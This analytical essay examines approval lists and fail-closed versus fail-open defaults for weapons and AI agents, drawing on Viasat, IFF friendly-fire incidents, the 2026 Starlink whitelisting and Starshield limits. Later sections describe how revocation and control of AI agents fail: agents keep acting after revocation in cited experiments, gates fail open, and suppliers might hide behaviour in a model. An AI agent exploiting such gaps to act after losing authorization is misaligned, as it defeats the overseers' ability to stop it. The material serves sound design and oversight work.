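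According to Viasat, the attack had two parts. Modems in Ukraine sent a flood of malicious traffic that made it hard for other modems to stay online. Meanwhile, an intruder got in through a badly configured remote-access device, reached the part of the network that Viasat used to manage its modems, and sent commands to a large number of them at once. The commands overwrote key data in the modems' memory, which left the modems unable to connect. The satellite was unharmed. The modems carried out the commands because they were built to accept instructions sent through the management channel. AI agents would do the same if an intruder reached the system that manages their credentials.

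The effect lasted well beyond the attack, and Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems to its distributors. In Germany, the wind-turbine maker Enercon lost remote contact with about 5,800 turbines. They kept generating electricity under their own automatic controls because their designers had not made routine operation depend on a live link.

Ukraine's army and police were among KA-SAT's users. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, gave conflicting accounts of how the attack affected the military. In March 2022 he called it a huge loss of communications at the very start of the war. That September he told the journalist Kim Zetter that people had misunderstood him. He said the military relied mainly on land lines and used satellite links as a backup, so the loss would have been grave only if the land lines had failed too.

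The second account is more detailed and fits what followed, since Ukrainian commanders kept directing the defense of Kyiv. But a government at war has reasons to play down its losses, and Ukraine has not published records of which units lost contact or for how long. Although the attack certainly disabled the modems, there is no good public evidence that it paralyzed the army, which had other links and soon added Starlink satellite terminals.

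### Aircraft that could not prove they were friendly

Military aircraft carry a transponder for "identification friend or foe" (IFF). A ship or missile battery sends a coded radio signal, and the transponder sends back a coded reply. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the equipment at either end may be faulty or the codes may not match.

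On the night of 22–23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery sent an identification request and received no reply. The battery crew believed they were the target, had about a minute to decide, and fired under their rules for self-defense.

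The British board of inquiry found faults with both the Tornado and the Patriot battery. It thought the Tornado's transponder had most likely lost power without warning the crew. The battery could send encrypted identification queries but had not loaded the codes for simpler, unencrypted ones, which would have given it a second way to identify a jet with a working transponder. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew also had limited information about nearby air traffic. The board criticized the Patriot's broad criteria for recognizing an anti-radiation missile, and training that taught crews to react quickly to threats rather than question the computer.

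Eleven days after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the encrypted IFF mode had performed poorly and that exercises had exposed the problem before the war. It also recommended more human oversight of the Patriot, which was designed to operate largely automatically.

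More than two decades after the Tornado was lost, the cruiser USS Gettysburg made a similar mistake. Early on 22 December 2024, local time, it shot down an F/A-18 Super Hornet from the carrier Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. The two aviators in the downed jet ejected and survived. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the shootdown came seven days after the ships entered the Red Sea and hours after their first attack on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The Houthis had retaliated with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the crew expected.

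This time the interrogating ship's own IFF system was malfunctioning, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that the operators who took over at a shift change did not know. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the crew did not clearly understand which identification functions still worked, and reports of failures had not accurately informed the decision-makers. Shortly before the incident, the ship had also reduced its main radar's coverage while a helicopter landed.

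The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for warning that a target may be friendly. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that commanders saw the danger too late to use it. The Navy's investigation found that the crew had made several mistakes in quick succession, and that hurried training and equipment breakdowns had been a problem for a long time. A summary reprinted by Seawaves also cites a lack of opportunities for integrated training. The IFF fault was therefore one of several causes, and a crew that knew about it could have looked for other evidence before firing.

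Neither inquiry blamed enemy interference with the IFF signals, but an enemy who could block them would cause the same lack of reply. Refusing to fire without positive identification would have saved the Tornado and the Super Hornet. It would also have left the Patriot crew exposed if the object had been a missile, because incoming missiles do not reply to IFF signals either. A machine making this decision would need a way to check whether its equipment was working, since a faulty interrogator and an aircraft that does not reply can look the same on the display.

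## Can whoever runs the approval list switch a force off?

In early February 2026, SpaceX stopped serving every Starlink terminal in Ukraine that was not on the Ukrainian government's list of verified terminals. Russian units there lost their satellite internet because their terminals were not listed. Nobody jammed the terminals or wiped their memory, the way an attacker had wiped Viasat's modems in 2022.

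The list controlled who could communicate, and no AI system needed its approval to act. But it had the same parts as the checks described earlier, with Ukraine's defense ministry as the decision point and SpaceX's network as the enforcement point. The arrangement failed closed, because a terminal missing from the list got no service.

### How Russian units came to rely on Starlink

SpaceX does not offer Starlink in Russia, so Russian units used smuggled terminals, which middlemen had activated in the names of people in other countries. Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026) describes drone crews streaming live video to command posts far behind the front, where officers directed individual soldiers by radio or text message.

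Ukraine put up with this for a long time because blocking unknown terminals would have hurt its own troops. The Insider's *No connection* reports about 200,000 terminals in Ukraine, only half of which came through official channels. Volunteers and soldiers had bought many of the army's terminals with their own money. In February 2024 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, said that cutting off service near the front would be "catastrophic" for Ukraine's drones.

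In late 2025 Russian crews began mounting the terminals on drones in large numbers. A satellite link is hard to jam, and it lets an operator steer toward a moving target from a safe distance. By January these drones were hitting vehicles up to 100 kilometers behind the front, according to *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group that maps the war. On 27 January drones struck a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed at least five people. The Insider calls this attack the formal pretext for Ukraine's campaign against the terminals.

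### Registration

SpaceX started with a speed limit. By 31 January it was cutting off terminals in Ukraine that moved too fast, since attack drones fly faster than most vehicles drive. Meduza reports that a terminal rebooted if it exceeded 90 kilometers per hour for two minutes, while *Ukraine Responds to Russia's Starlink Use* (Lapaiev, 2026) gives the limit as 75. The limit also affected Ukrainian units. *Can Starlink block Russian drones?*, from Euromaidan Press, reported that Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defense minister, apologized to them and called the measure temporary.

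On 2 February Fedorov, by then defense minister, announced the list. Owners had to submit their terminals' identifying numbers. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's user guide, *Countering russian drones*, told military units to have communications officers enter the numbers in DELTA, the army's battlefield management system. Businesses were to apply through Diia, the state's online services portal, from 3 February. Civilians had to go to a government service center with an identity document and a taxpayer number, and anyone with several terminals had to bring them all.

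Meduza reported that individuals could register one terminal online, but the ministry ruled out online registration for security reasons in its FAQ, *How to complete Starlink verification*. In-person registration made it harder for a collaborator to sign up terminals remotely for Russian troops.

The first batch contained every terminal submitted by 23:59 on 3 February. Russian bloggers reported losing service on 4 February, and the outage was widespread by the next day. Fedorov confirmed on 5 February that the first listed terminals were working and that the Russian ones were blocked. Later applicants had to wait up to 48 hours. They could not check whether a terminal was on the list, and the ministry would not yet explain who would run the database or how to appeal a block.

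Some Ukrainian units also lost service because they had not registered in time. Beskrestnov acknowledged this on 5 February, according to The Washington Times (2026). But *Russians cut off from the Starlink system*, by the Polish research institute OSW, cites him as saying that it caused no serious problems and that the vast majority of users had registered. He was responsible for the issue at the ministry, so he had a reason to play down failures.

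Several things slowed registration. Some owners feared the army would seize terminals they had paid for, and the ministry had to promise it would not. The service centers had long queues because Russian strikes on the power grid had left most of them running on backup electricity. Russia was therefore delaying Ukraine's approvals without attacking the list. A unit whose only link was a blocked terminal also had to find another way to send in its number.

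### What Russia lost

Accounts from the front differed. Beskrestnov wrote that Russian command and control had "completely collapsed". The Russian war correspondent Alexander Sladkov wrote that control had fallen back to the level of 2022 in some sectors, and a Russian soldier who runs a blog put it at the level of early 2023. Russia's deputy defense minister said that drone operations had not suffered, but pro-war bloggers dismissed the claim as public relations.

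Ukraine's General Staff counted 338 clashes on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day from 2 to 8 February. The Insider notes that the average for January and February was about 180 a day, so the drop reflects an unusually violent day followed by a nearly normal week rather than a collapse in Russian attacks. The fall also began two days before Russian troops reported losing service. The speed limit was already in force when the fall began, but it hindered drones more than infantry. However, bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026) reported that a General Staff source told Interfax-Ukraine attacks had declined in some areas.

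The best-known figure comes from the news agency AFP, which used ISW's data to calculate that Ukraine regained 201 square kilometers from 11 to 15 February, its fastest advance since the summer of 2023. BSS's *Ukraine made fastest battlefield gain in 2.5 years last week* (2026), a reprint of AFP's report, divides the total into 72 square kilometers that Kyiv and military analysts considered Russian-controlled and 129 that Russia's army only claimed. Ukraine may never have lost some of those 129 square kilometers. A soldier quoted by Gwara Media said it made him laugh to read about the liberation of villages that had been free for two months. The Insider mentions a more conservative estimate of 49 square kilometers for the main sectors of the advance.

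Russia's advance slowed but did not stop. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Moscow’s territorial gains falter as world marks fourth anniversary of Russia’s invasion* (2026) cites figures from the Ukrainian mapping project DeepState, in which weekly Russian gains fell from 90 square kilometers at the end of January to 21 in the week of 16 to 22 February. NV's *Ukraine pushes Russian forces back, no defense collapse on front predicted* (2026) reports that ISW's figures also fell, from 141 square kilometers in the last week of January to 74 in the week of 8 to 14 February. But the weekly totals had varied widely since November, and in mid-February ISW still estimated a net Russian gain for the month.

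At the same time, Ukraine had moved large forces to the sectors where it advanced, and the Russian government was restricting Telegram, which its troops used to pass information. Stuart (2026), in *Ukraine reclaims more than 200km of territory*, reports that Russian bloggers complained that passing information between units and command posts now took hours instead of minutes. ISW judged that the Ukrainian counterattacks were "likely" exploiting the block. That seems right, but nobody can say how much of the ground Ukraine would have regained without it.

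The clearest loss was in long-range drone strikes. Rubikon, the Russian unit that specialized in them, stopped publishing videos of strikes deep behind the lines. But ISW did not expect Russia's campaign against Ukrainian supply lines to stop. Russia still had glide bombs that could fly up to 200 kilometers and drones that carried smaller drones toward the target. Its crews could also control drones far out of direct range through a mesh network, in which each aircraft relays the signal to the next. After the block, a Ukrainian spokesman in the south reported fewer strikes by small drones and more by glide bombs.

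### How Russian forces adapted

At first many Russian troops went back to radios, often civilian Chinese models, and to field telephones connected by cable. On 9 February Beskrestnov reported mass deliveries of terminals for Yamal and Express, two series of Russian satellites. Yamal was a poor substitute for Starlink. Its satellites orbit much higher, so the signal arrives with a delay. One group of soldiers complained that they had to look up a code on the internet to set up the dish. The dishes were also large enough to help Ukrainian forces find command posts.

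Others tried to get back onto the list. Russian agents paid Ukrainian residents to register terminals in their own names, and Ukraine's prisoner-of-war agency said they were also blackmailing the families of captured soldiers. One Russian channel claimed to know of 200 successful registrations. Ukrainian hackers offered fake registration services on Telegram. According to The Insider, they collected the locations of nearly 2,500 Russian terminals and almost $6,000 in fees, and identified 31 Ukrainians willing to register terminals for Russia.

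The list could show that somebody in Ukraine had vouched for a terminal, but not who was holding it. A stolen signing key causes the same problem.

In February ISW estimated that Russia would need at least half a year to recreate some of what it had done with Starlink. That was about right. Russia's planned replacement is Rassvet, a network of low-orbit satellites. On 1 September, *Russia’s Starlink rival falters as latest satellite batch stalls in low orbit* (Thomas, 2026) reported that none of the 16 satellites launched in July had reached the 550-kilometer benchmark. By October, however, Rassvet was steering Russian drones over the front, according to *As Starlink Falters for Ukraine, Russia's Rival Rassvet Network Is Already Flying* (Kirichenko, 2026). Ukrainian military intelligence says Russia also uses it for military communications, as *Russia using own version of Starlink for military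 comms over Ukraine* (Flynn, 2026) reported in November. A full replacement may still be years away because Russia also lacks ground terminals, according to *Russia's Starlink Rival Faces Problems In Orbit And Threats On The Ground* (Gutterman).

### What the case proves about approval lists

The Starlink case is good evidence that whoever runs an approval list can take a capability away from an army along a whole front within a day or two. Ukraine and SpaceX had to identify only the Ukrainian terminals, because every terminal not on the list stopped working. This cut off smuggled Russian terminals without anyone having to find them, but any Ukrainian unit whose terminal was missed also lost service.

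This case is much weaker evidence that such a list can stop an army. Russian soldiers lost a means of communication, but their guns and drones did not need SpaceX's approval to fire, so the soldiers could switch to a worse link and keep fighting. The warhead of the loitering munition described earlier will not arm unless headquarters has signed an order that the munition's chip accepts, and a backup link cannot replace that signature. In this respect, a list of approvals for weapons would give its keeper more power than Ukraine had over the Russian units.

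In another respect, running the approval list might give less power to switch off a force than running Starlink does. A Starlink terminal needs the network every second it is in use, while a munition that already has a valid order can act on it until the order expires or a revocation arrives.

SpaceX and the ministry also used the list as they intended, to cut off people who had no right to the service, so the case did not involve an outside attack on the list. Someone who broke into the database and deleted entries could have cut off Ukrainian units in the same way, perhaps with worse results, because Starlink is the main means of communication and command for Ukraine's whole army. Russia was also relying on a network whose owner was cooperating with its enemy. Few armies would choose to do that, so the party able to cut off an army's service is more likely to be a supplier or an ally.

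### When an ally holds the switch

Ukraine had that experience eight months later. Its faster drones relied on Starshield, SpaceX's service for defense and government customers, which had kept working at speeds where ordinary Starlink did not. On 14 October 2026 Beskrestnov reported that Starshield terminals now worked only up to about 160 kilometers per hour. The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports that Ukraine's forces had received no warning and that several missions failed. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that the limit fell to between 60 and 80 kilometers per hour the next day and rose again a day later.

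Kyiv and Washington were then arguing over Ukrainian strikes on Russian oil refineries. On 13 October President Volodymyr Zelensky had said that the Trump administration was threatening to stop sharing intelligence unless the strikes ended. America 2.0's *Starlink in Ukraine* (2026) quotes a post in which Musk wrote that the US government owns and controls Starshield and that limits on it are "decided by the US military and ultimately POTUS" (the president). The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) reports that two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House.

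The reason for the order is less certain than its source. PBS News' *Trump administration offers mixed messages on limits to Ukraine's Starshield access* (2026) describes officials and their allies blaming one another and giving inconsistent explanations. On 23 October Zelensky said the limits remained despite assurances from President Trump (Meduza, *Zelensky says speed restrictions remain on Starlink and its military version, Starshield*, 2026). The United States restored the speeds at about that time, but on 12 November Zelensky said it had slowed the service again (Shanklin, *Zelenskyy says Starshield has been slowed again, endangering Ukraine's defense*, 2026).

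All the affected Ukrainian terminals were legitimate. Whoever controls a service can cancel an approval or attach conditions to it. For example, a speed limit stops fast drones but leaves a headquarters online. A partial restriction is useful for pressuring an ally because the controller can tighten or relax it from day to day without causing a collapse. Meduza concluded that Washington was not trying to cripple Ukraine's command system immediately.

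Ukraine had little to fall back on. In February Lapaiev had warned that it depended on a single private provider with no real alternative. An earlier warning came in the fall of 2022, when Musk reportedly ordered Starlink shut down during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in the Kherson region because he feared a Russian nuclear response. The decision was up to a company's chief executive then and apparently up to a foreign government in 2026, and Ukrainian commanders could not overrule either.

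### Who should be able to stop a military AI model?

If an army sends its requests to an AI supplier's own servers, the supplier can refuse to answer them or replace the model with a different version. The supplier cannot change a copy that the army runs on its own computers without access to those computers.

The Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued about this in court in 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. In a March court filing, government lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable its model or change its behavior before or during a military operation if the company thought the military was crossing its limits. An Anthropic executive replied in a sworn statement that the company could not do this because it had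 no remote kill switch, its staff could not log in to the military's systems, and any update needed approval from the government and its cloud provider.

The company's reply addresses the fear of a sudden shutdown well, but it is weaker on behavior that a supplier trains into a model before delivery, because whoever approves an update may not be able to detect that behavior. It also leaves the cloud provider able to switch the model off. And any supplier can decline to provide the next version, which over a year or two could leave an army with an outdated model even if nobody interferes with the one it has.

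A government can also act against the supplier. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. This reversed the roles in the Pentagon's complaint, because the state took models away from a company's customers. A ministry whose payments agent ran on one of those models would have had to wait 19 days or switch to another model.

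*Silicon Valley can't own the Pentagon's kill switch*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that when a mission depends on an AI system, the US government needs both the legal right and the technical means to shut that system down, freeze it at a version officials have approved, or go back to an older one. The piece also argues that the government must be able to keep essential operations going if it falls out with the vendor. Freezing a version matters because testers approve a particular model, and a later update can change its behavior. Being able to go back to an earlier version protects the army when an update turns out badly. Accountability is another argument for government control, since voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon but not a company's chief executive.

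There are good reasons to leave the supplier some of this power. The supplier usually knows the model best and may be the first to find a dangerous flaw. A frozen version stays unrepaired until the government accepts a fix, and an enemy who finds a way to manipulate that version can keep doing so. A supplier that can cut off customers can also act against thieves and smugglers, as SpaceX did against Russian units. And if obedient software has replaced the soldiers and officials who might have refused to take part in unlawful use, a company that refuses is one of the few remaining obstacles.

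The government seems to have a stronger case for freezing and restoring a model than for being the only party that can ever refuse. An army cannot plan an operation around a model that a company may alter halfway through. But a supplier can still refuse by setting limits in the contract and declining to sell the next version, and neither lets it switch the model off during a battle. The weakness of this compromise is that a supplier who learns of an abuse after delivery can do little except go to court or tell the public.

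For an ally that buys American technology, US government control may be no improvement, as Ukraine found with Starshield. Such a country would need its own copy of the model, its own computers to run it on, and its own signing keys. Few countries can build a frontier model, but one with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can run without its developer's permission. The country must then find and repair the model's faults itself.

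The off switch still exists if control of it moves from a company to a ministry. The system has to verify who sent a remote stop command, as it would any other order, or an enemy who reaches the channel can shut the model down. Even with verification, an enemy who blocks the channel can keep the rightful owner from stopping a model that has gone wrong.

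## Should a system stop or carry on when it cannot verify an order?

Headquarters might order a strike at 14:00 and cancel it at 14:30 because a bus has stopped beside the target. If the enemy is jamming the link, the cancellation never reaches the loitering munition, whose chip still holds a signed order valid until 16:00. The munition's designers must decide in advance whether the chip should arm the warhead while the link is down.

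Stopping is usually the better default for a weapon that would do far more harm by hitting the wrong target than by missing the right one. Carrying on is usually better for a gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles. Peacetime experience is a poor guide because an enemy can cause more faults than accidents do and can send forged orders while verification is down.

### Why nobody can avoid the choice

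During a partition, when the network breaks apart, a unit cannot both act immediately and be sure that nobody has cancelled its approval. This follows from the CAP (consistency, availability and partition tolerance) theorem, under which no system can guarantee both consistency and availability if its network can break apart. Consistency means that every answer matches the latest state of the whole system, and availability means that every request eventually gets an answer.

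Gilbert and Lynch's *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* sketches a proof about servers that cannot exchange messages. Applied to the munition, the proof compares a case where headquarters has left the order standing with one where it has cancelled the order. The jammer blocks every message, so the chip receives nothing in either case and has to behave the same way in both. It will therefore either arm despite a cancellation or refuse an order that still stands.

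Waiting does not help, because the unit could hear ten more minutes of silence whether or not headquarters had cancelled the order. A better AI model might notice the bus on its camera, but it still could not tell whether the order had been cancelled. Gilbert and Lynch add that the same error can occur on an unbroken network if a message is slow enough, since the receiver cannot tell a late message from a lost one. Designers therefore have to set a time limit after which the unit follows its default, and that limit must be short for a munition with twenty minutes of fuel.

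Headquarters could promise never to cancel an order before it expires. The chip could then safely treat the order as valid until 16:00, but headquarters would have no way to save the bus.

Headquarters may also wrongly believe that a cancellation has worked. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) built a network of eight gateways that each stored a copy of an AI agent's permission. Two receivers acknowledged and saved a signed revocation, but the researchers had blocked one of them from passing it on to its four gateways. Those gateways kept accepting requests, and 112 of 225 actions took effect after the sender's records showed successful delivery. The proportion depends on how the researchers divided the requests among the gateways, so it does not indicate how often this would happen in practice. In another test, where an agent chose its own next steps, 145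 of its actions took effect after the revocation, but none did when the revocation reached the gateways.

One remedy is to treat a revocation as complete only when every agent has confirmed it. Parakhin (2026) points out in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* that a single offline agent then makes the process hang or fail open. Parakhin also simulates other remedies for an agent that performs 100 actions per time step. After revocation, the agent performed 6,000 unauthorized actions when its credential lasted 60 steps, but 50 when the credential ran out after 50 uses. The stricter limit also makes it easier for a jammer to stop the agent. At 100 actions per step, an agent that has lost its link uses up 50 actions in half a step, so it stops 120 times sooner than one with a fresh 60-step credential.

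### What each mistake costs

When a unit cannot verify an order, stopping risks a loss *B* from blocking a legitimate order, and carrying on risks a harm *H* from obeying an illegitimate one. Let *m* be the chance that the unverified order is illegitimate. For the munition, whose chip can check signatures without a link, an illegitimate order is one that headquarters has cancelled or that an enemy has signed with a stolen key. For the ministry's payments gateway, which needs approval from a remote decision point for every batch, it is any batch the ministry would have refused.

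Stopping costs (1 − *m*) × *B* on average, because it does damage only when the order was good. Carrying on costs *m* × *H*. Stopping is therefore better when

*m* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

The threshold can vary widely, as two examples with invented numbers show. If a missed strike by the munition does 1 unit of harm and a wrongful strike does 50, the threshold is 1/51, so the munition should stop if more than about 2 percent of unverifiable orders are bad. If a defensive gun does 50 units of harm by failing to fire at a real missile and 10 by firing when it should not, its threshold is 50/60, so it should carry on unless more than about 83 percent of unverifiable orders are bad.

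The values of *B* and *H* for the gun depend on where it is. If friendly aircraft are flying nearby, as they were when the Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado, the harm from a wrongful shot might be 200 instead of 10. The threshold then falls to 20 percent. A designer who fixes one default at the factory is guessing at both values for every place where the army may use the gun.

ARI, a US advocacy group that works on AI policy, makes a similar distinction between weapons. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force, but would exempt defensive systems that must act immediately.

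The rule treats each order separately, which can mislead if one jammer stops every munition at once. A force that misses ten strikes during an enemy assault may lose its position, while the same number of misses spread over ten weeks may matter little. Harm can also grow faster than the number of orders, since one stolen key could turn a whole stock of munitions against its owner. The designer therefore has to estimate *B* and *H* for the worst day as well as for an average one.

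When *B* is high, troops will also look for ways around a strict check that keeps blocking good orders, as many users of the NESTOR encryption sets did in Vietnam.

### When the enemy sets the odds

In peacetime, a designer can estimate *m* from records of past faults. Suppose the munition's link is down for 2 percent of orders, and 0.5 percent of the orders it cannot verify are illegitimate, mostly because of late cancellations. With *B* = 1 and *H* = 50, the expected loss per order from stopping is 0.02 × 0.995 × 1, or about 0.02. The expected loss from carrying on is 0.02 × 0.005 × 50, or 0.005. Carrying on is therefore the better choice on these figures, with about a quarter of the expected loss.

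Suppose that in a war the enemy jams the link for 40 percent of orders. Count the harm of failing to carry out a good order as 1 and the harm of carrying out an illegitimate one as 50. If the munition carries on without verification, the enemy has a reason to send forged orders, so suppose that 10 percent of unverifiable orders are illegitimate. The expected harm is then 0.4 × 0.1 × 50, or 2 per order. If the munition stops, forged orders achieve nothing, and the expected harm is about 0.4 per order, nearly all of it from good orders that the munition did not carry out.

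| Conditions (all numbers invented) | Orders the unit cannot verify | Illegitimate share of those orders | Cost of stopping, per order | Cost of carrying on, per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary faults | 2% | 0.5% | about 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Jamming and forged orders | 40% | 10% if the unit carries on | about 0.4 | 2 |

Relying on peacetime fault rates can therefore lead to the wrong default. Those rates measure accidents, and an enemy can raise both the number of outages and the share of forged orders. With these numbers, stopping becomes the better policy overall once about 0.9 percent of orders arrive under attack. A weapon that spends years in peacetime exercises and a few weeks at war could build up a long record that makes carrying on look safe.

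A munition that stops when it cannot verify an order is still vulnerable to attack. An enemy with only a jammer can raise the munition's loss per order twentyfold, from 0.02 to 0.4.

Carrying on is sometimes better even after allowing for the enemy's response. For the defensive gun, with *B* = 50 and *H* = 10, the same attack causes a loss of about 20 per order if the gun stops and only 0.4 if it carries on. Stopping becomes better only if the enemy sends more than five forged orders for every genuine one. An enemy who can transmit freely may be able to do that, so a gun that carries on should have some other evidence of a threat, such as its own radar showing a fast object approaching the ship.

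### The case for inaction, and the jamming objection

Burak Oktenli, who wants the binding check outside the AI model, argues in a piece for the Modern War Institute that a system without approval should not act. He reasons that an AI system can finish an action before its human supervisor has time to react, so if the system goes ahead unless somebody objects, the commander is responsible for a decision he or she never made.

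Oktenli would have the system pause for a limited time before a high-stakes action and abort if approval does not arrive. The strictness of the check would depend on the action. A system might collect sensor data or change position on its own, but a human would have to explicitly approve a strike near protected civilian infrastructure. In the cost rule, *H* varies from one action to the next even on the same weapon, so a single default for the whole weapon is probably wrong.

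The right length for the pause depends partly on how fast people can understand a situation. According to ARI, they need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture, and extra time keeps helping until about seven. Part of ARI's evidence comes from a laboratory study of drivers of automated cars, so the figures may not transfer well to a crew under fire. Five seconds is also far too short to repair a jammed link, so the weapon still needs a default in case the link stays down.

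The main objection to stopping is that an enemy could then protect itself by jamming constantly. Writing for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli replies that the enemy is jamming anyway, and also cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its limits on time, place and other conditions should end the engagement or get further input from an operator.

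Oktenli is right that jamming doesn't make a doubtful order any safer to obey. If forged orders tend to arrive during jamming, losing the link is a sign that *m* has risen. A small rise is enough to justify stopping the munition, whose threshold is only 2 percent, but not the gun.

His reply is weaker on the enemy's incentives. An enemy who already jams has a reason to jam more if doing so stops the weapons completely. How much this protects the enemy depends on what else the defender can use. A missile whose target commanders approved beforehand could destroy the jammer. But if every weapon that can reach the jammer needs live approval, the jammer protects itself as well as the troops around it. A force that stops by default therefore needs some weapons that do not depend on the link, or units that keep some of their permissions when they lose it.

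ARI acknowledges that a cut link is the strongest military argument for autonomy, because without autonomy a platform can go inert instead of continuing its mission. But while the link is cut, nobody can recall a weapon that has made a mistake. ARI concludes that human approval should be the norm in lethal attacks and that commanders should have to justify exceptions.

A default of inaction also has to work properly when someone lifts it. After the Tornado was shot down in 2003, the US Army kept Patriot launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. Standby kept the launchers from firing, as intended. But according to ARI, the tactical director then ordered them to ready status, intending only to prepare them, and the system automatically engaged a second aircraft, killing a US Navy pilot. The director either did not know that readying the launchers would cause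 the system to fire or forgot it under pressure.

### Why browsers stopped asking

Web browsers faced this choice for years. If someone steals a website's private key, the certificate authority that issued the site's certificate can revoke it. A browser can check with the authority's server whether a certificate is still valid, but it also needs a rule for when the server doesn't respond. Web engineers call rejecting the certificate "hard-fail" (failing closed) and accepting it "soft-fail" (failing open).

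Adam Langley, a Google engineer who worked on the Chrome browser, wrote on his blog, ImperialViolet (2014), that everyone used soft-fail, which means accepting a certificate when the check for whether it has been revoked gets no answer. He had given one reason in ImperialViolet (2011). If browsers insisted on an answer, an outage at a certificate authority could make huge sections of the web unreachable. The authority's server would then be an excellent target for anyone who wanted to disrupt the web.

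Soft-fail made the check almost useless against the attackers it was supposed to stop. To impersonate a website, an attacker usually has to control part of the victim's connection, and can then block the revocation check too. On ImperialViolet (2012), Langley compared the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", because it worked 99 percent of the time but not when it was needed. The check was also slow. When it succeeded, it took a median of about 300 milliseconds and a mean of nearly a second.

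Langley acknowledged that the check can work against an attacker close to the website's server, who may be unable to block checks that users make from elsewhere. But such an attacker can also obtain new certificates from many authorities and switch between them.

Some critics defended soft-fail. Langley summarized their argument on ImperialViolet (2014): a user downloads a list of revoked certificates while nobody is attacking, and the stored list protects the user later. This is reasonable for old revocations. A munition could likewise load the latest revocation list just before takeoff and refuse any key on it, even while jammed. But the list would not contain a key that headquarters revoked an hour after takeoff.

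Chrome had by then largely replaced live checks with a list of revocations that Google sent to browsers. The critics complained that this list omitted many revocations, and Langley agreed that it was imperfect. He had hoped to send only the important revocations, but that required certificate authorities to separate suspected thefts from routine changes, which they mostly had not done.

Since then, the web has moved further away from live checks. Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, shut down its service for answering these checks in August 2025. Firefox began distributing a compressed list that covers nearly all revoked certificates. The web also relies more on expiry, which works even if an attacker blocks every message. In April 2025, certificate authorities and browser makers voted to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and to 47 by March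 2029. Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last only about six days.

Weapons designers can copy this only in part. A website that renews its certificate a few weeks before expiry can survive a long outage at the certificate authority, but a munition whose order lasts two hours would be left without a valid one in a three-hour outage. Browsers also had good reasons to choose soft-fail, since a failed check on an ordinary day almost always meant a slow server, and refusing would have blocked millions of harmless visits. After its June 2025 outage, Google similarly promised to make its own policy checks fail open. For a weapon, *H* is much larger, and an enemy who holds a stolen key may also control the jammer, so they could send a forged order and then jam the link to block the revocation.

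### What failing closed has cost AI agents in tests

Refusing unauthorized actions barely slows an agent down if the check runs on the same machine. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, gave an agent's software invalid authority in 100 trials. The version that failed open carried out all 100 actions, and the simplest version that failed closed carried out none. Both handled about 319 operations a second on Linux.

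Xu's most complete version also kept durable records so that it could recover after a crash, and it ran at about one-seventh of the speed. When Xu caused faults in writing those records, this version left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. It saved the record only after sending the action, so an unresolved action might already have happened. In the payments gateway, money could have left the ministry while the payment still looked unfinished.

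If the link breaks after a payment has started, trying again might pay a household twice. In Xu's tests of crashes and repeated requests, the simpler versions repeated an action in 117 of 200 trials, whether they failed open or closed. The complete version never did, because each action had a fixed identity that the target system could recognize. To make a system fail safely, the designer therefore has to decide what happens when the link breaks after an action has started, as well as make the system refuse to start unapproved actions.

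An attacker may be able to stop a system without breaking the link. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a decision point that had to save each decision in a database before answering. Shaw disrupted the database, the network and other components for 20 seconds at a time. During most of these faults, the decision point refused nearly every request from agents that had to fail closed. Once the fault ended, service usually returned within about a second.

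Slowing the database had almost the same effect as stopping it. When Shaw added 50 milliseconds of delay in each direction, only 173 of 1,415 requests from these agents received a decision. The decision point makes several trips to the database for each request, so small delays add up and requests in the queue time out. An adversary who can slow the connection slightly could stop most of the agents, and the operators might see only a slow network.

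Limited capacity is another weakness. One customer's agents could get about 58 decisions a second before delays became too long. A single compromised agent sending requests at that rate might crowd out every other agent in its organization. Fatmi's gate, which kept its records in a local ledger, handled 7,800 actions a minute, or 130 a second.

The product Shaw tested fails open by default, although its documentation recommends failing closed for agents whose rules are binding. When it fails open, the action runs and the software records that nobody approved it. When Shaw killed the database, all 1,888 calls in this setting ran, 62 of them with only such a record. An auditor could use the record to recover an improper payment, but after an improper strike it would only help establish who was to blame.

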